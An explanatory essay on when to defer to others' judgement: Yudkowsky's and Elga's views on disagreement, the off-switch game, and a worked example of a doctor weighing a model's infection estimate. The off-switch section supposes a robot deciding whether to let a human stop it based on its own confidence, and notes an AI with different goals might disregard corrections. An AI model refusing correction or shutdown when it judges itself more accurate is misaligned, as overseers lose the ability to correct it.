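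He recommends spending most of your time on the question itself and less on how reliable you and others are. He also recommends recording how often other people turn out to be right, and raising your opinion of anyone who is right more often than you expected, until you are no longer wrong about them in a predictable direction. This is much like efficiency, applied to your estimate of someone else's accuracy.

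Yudkowsky learned this partly from a disagreement with a colleague, Anna Salamon. He wanted to write a careful script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort they can't get back). She thought they should find volunteers and improvise a session. He heard her reasons, trusted his own judgement and spent about two months on a script that failed. He concluded that he was no better than she was at telling which of them was thinking more clearly, and he has been slower to disagree with her since. Following the person with the better public record would not have helped, because Yudkowsky had the better record at the time.

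Elga argues for more routine deference. Suppose you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races. You see horse A win, and your friend sees horse B win. If it were reasonable to be 70% confident that you were right, then after many such disagreements you could conclude from the disagreements alone that you were the better judge. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that you should think each of you is equally likely to be right. More generally, on this view, how much you should defer to an adviser depends on how likely you thought the adviser was to be right if you disagreed, before you considered the question.

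One objection is that this would leave people with no firm opinions on anything controversial. Elga replies that deep disagreements often involve so many connected questions that neither person has a neutral way to rate the other. Two friends who disagree about abortion, for example, may also disagree about souls, rights and what makes someone good at ethics. But he accepts that his view requires much more deference than most people show.

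A neutral standpoint exists when people and an AI have answered hundreds of scored questions. If the AI was right in 95% of past disagreements of a certain kind, Elga's rule gives it about a 95% chance of being right in the next one. Yudkowsky's advice to adjust to observed accuracy leads to much the same result. Elga and Yudkowsky differ more about exceptions, since Yudkowsky would let people judge when the usual record doesn't apply. Studies of experts who overrule AI systems suggest that people are often bad at this. On questions without a scored record, such as which ethical theory is right, neither approach gives a clear answer about how far to defer.

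### When an AI would learn something from a human correction

The same reasoning applies when an AI has to decide whether to accept a person's correction. In the off-switch game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a human decide whether to stop it. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

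Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always knows whether the action is good, letting the human decide is worth 6 on average, because the human will allow the good action and stop the bad one. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, this falls to 6 − 10e, so the robot should let the human decide as long as the human is wrong less than 40% of the time. But if the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, it should let the human decide only if the human is wrong less than 5% of the time.

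A human correction is therefore useful to such a robot only if the human knows something that the robot doesn't. A superintelligence could be efficient relative to people about physics and still learn from them what they want, because they have private information about it. If it became efficient about their wishes too, it would have nothing to learn from being stopped. An AI with different goals might not care what a correction shows about people's wishes, however uncertain it was about them, so people can't rely on that uncertainty alone to keep control.

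### A doctor who disagrees with a model

The numbers in this example are invented. A patient has a fever, and a model estimates from his record that he has a 10% chance of having an infection that people catch from rats. His doctor has read the same record and thinks the chance is 30%. A missed infection does four times as much harm as unnecessary treatment, so she should treat him if the chance is above 20%.

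The doctor can look up what happened in similar disagreements. For 200 past patients, the model estimated about a 10% chance of infection, while doctors with the same record estimated about 30%. Twenty of those patients, or 10%, had the infection, so the doctors' disagreement added no information to the model's estimate. Treating all 200 would have prevented 80 units of harm in the 20 infected patients and caused 180 in the others. The doctor should therefore adopt the model's 10% and not treat her patient for this infection, even if she can't find the flaw in her own reasoning.

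Suppose the patient mentions that he spent the weekend clearing out a shed full of rats. This isn't in his record, and the doctor knows that such contact is six times as common among infected patients as among otherwise similar patients without the infection. The model's 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The new fact multiplies these odds by six, which gives 6 to 9, or a 40% chance of infection, so she should treat him.

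She should not apply the new fact to her own 30%, which would give 72%. The past cases showed that her reading of the record was too pessimistic, and the shed doesn't change that. She is treating the model as one of Elga's gurus by asking what probability it would give if it had her information. If the model can take new information, she should add the shed to its input and run it again. It might give 30% because few rats in that area carry the infection, and she would then have good reason to prefer its figure to her own calculation. She should also check that the record doesn't already list the patient as a pest controller, because the model's estimate would then include some of the risk from rats.

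The patient can accept the figure of 40% and still reasonably refuse treatment and wait. If the drug can damage hearing and he is a violinist, he may consider unnecessary treatment as bad as a missed infection. Treatment then makes sense for him only if the chance of infection is above 50%.
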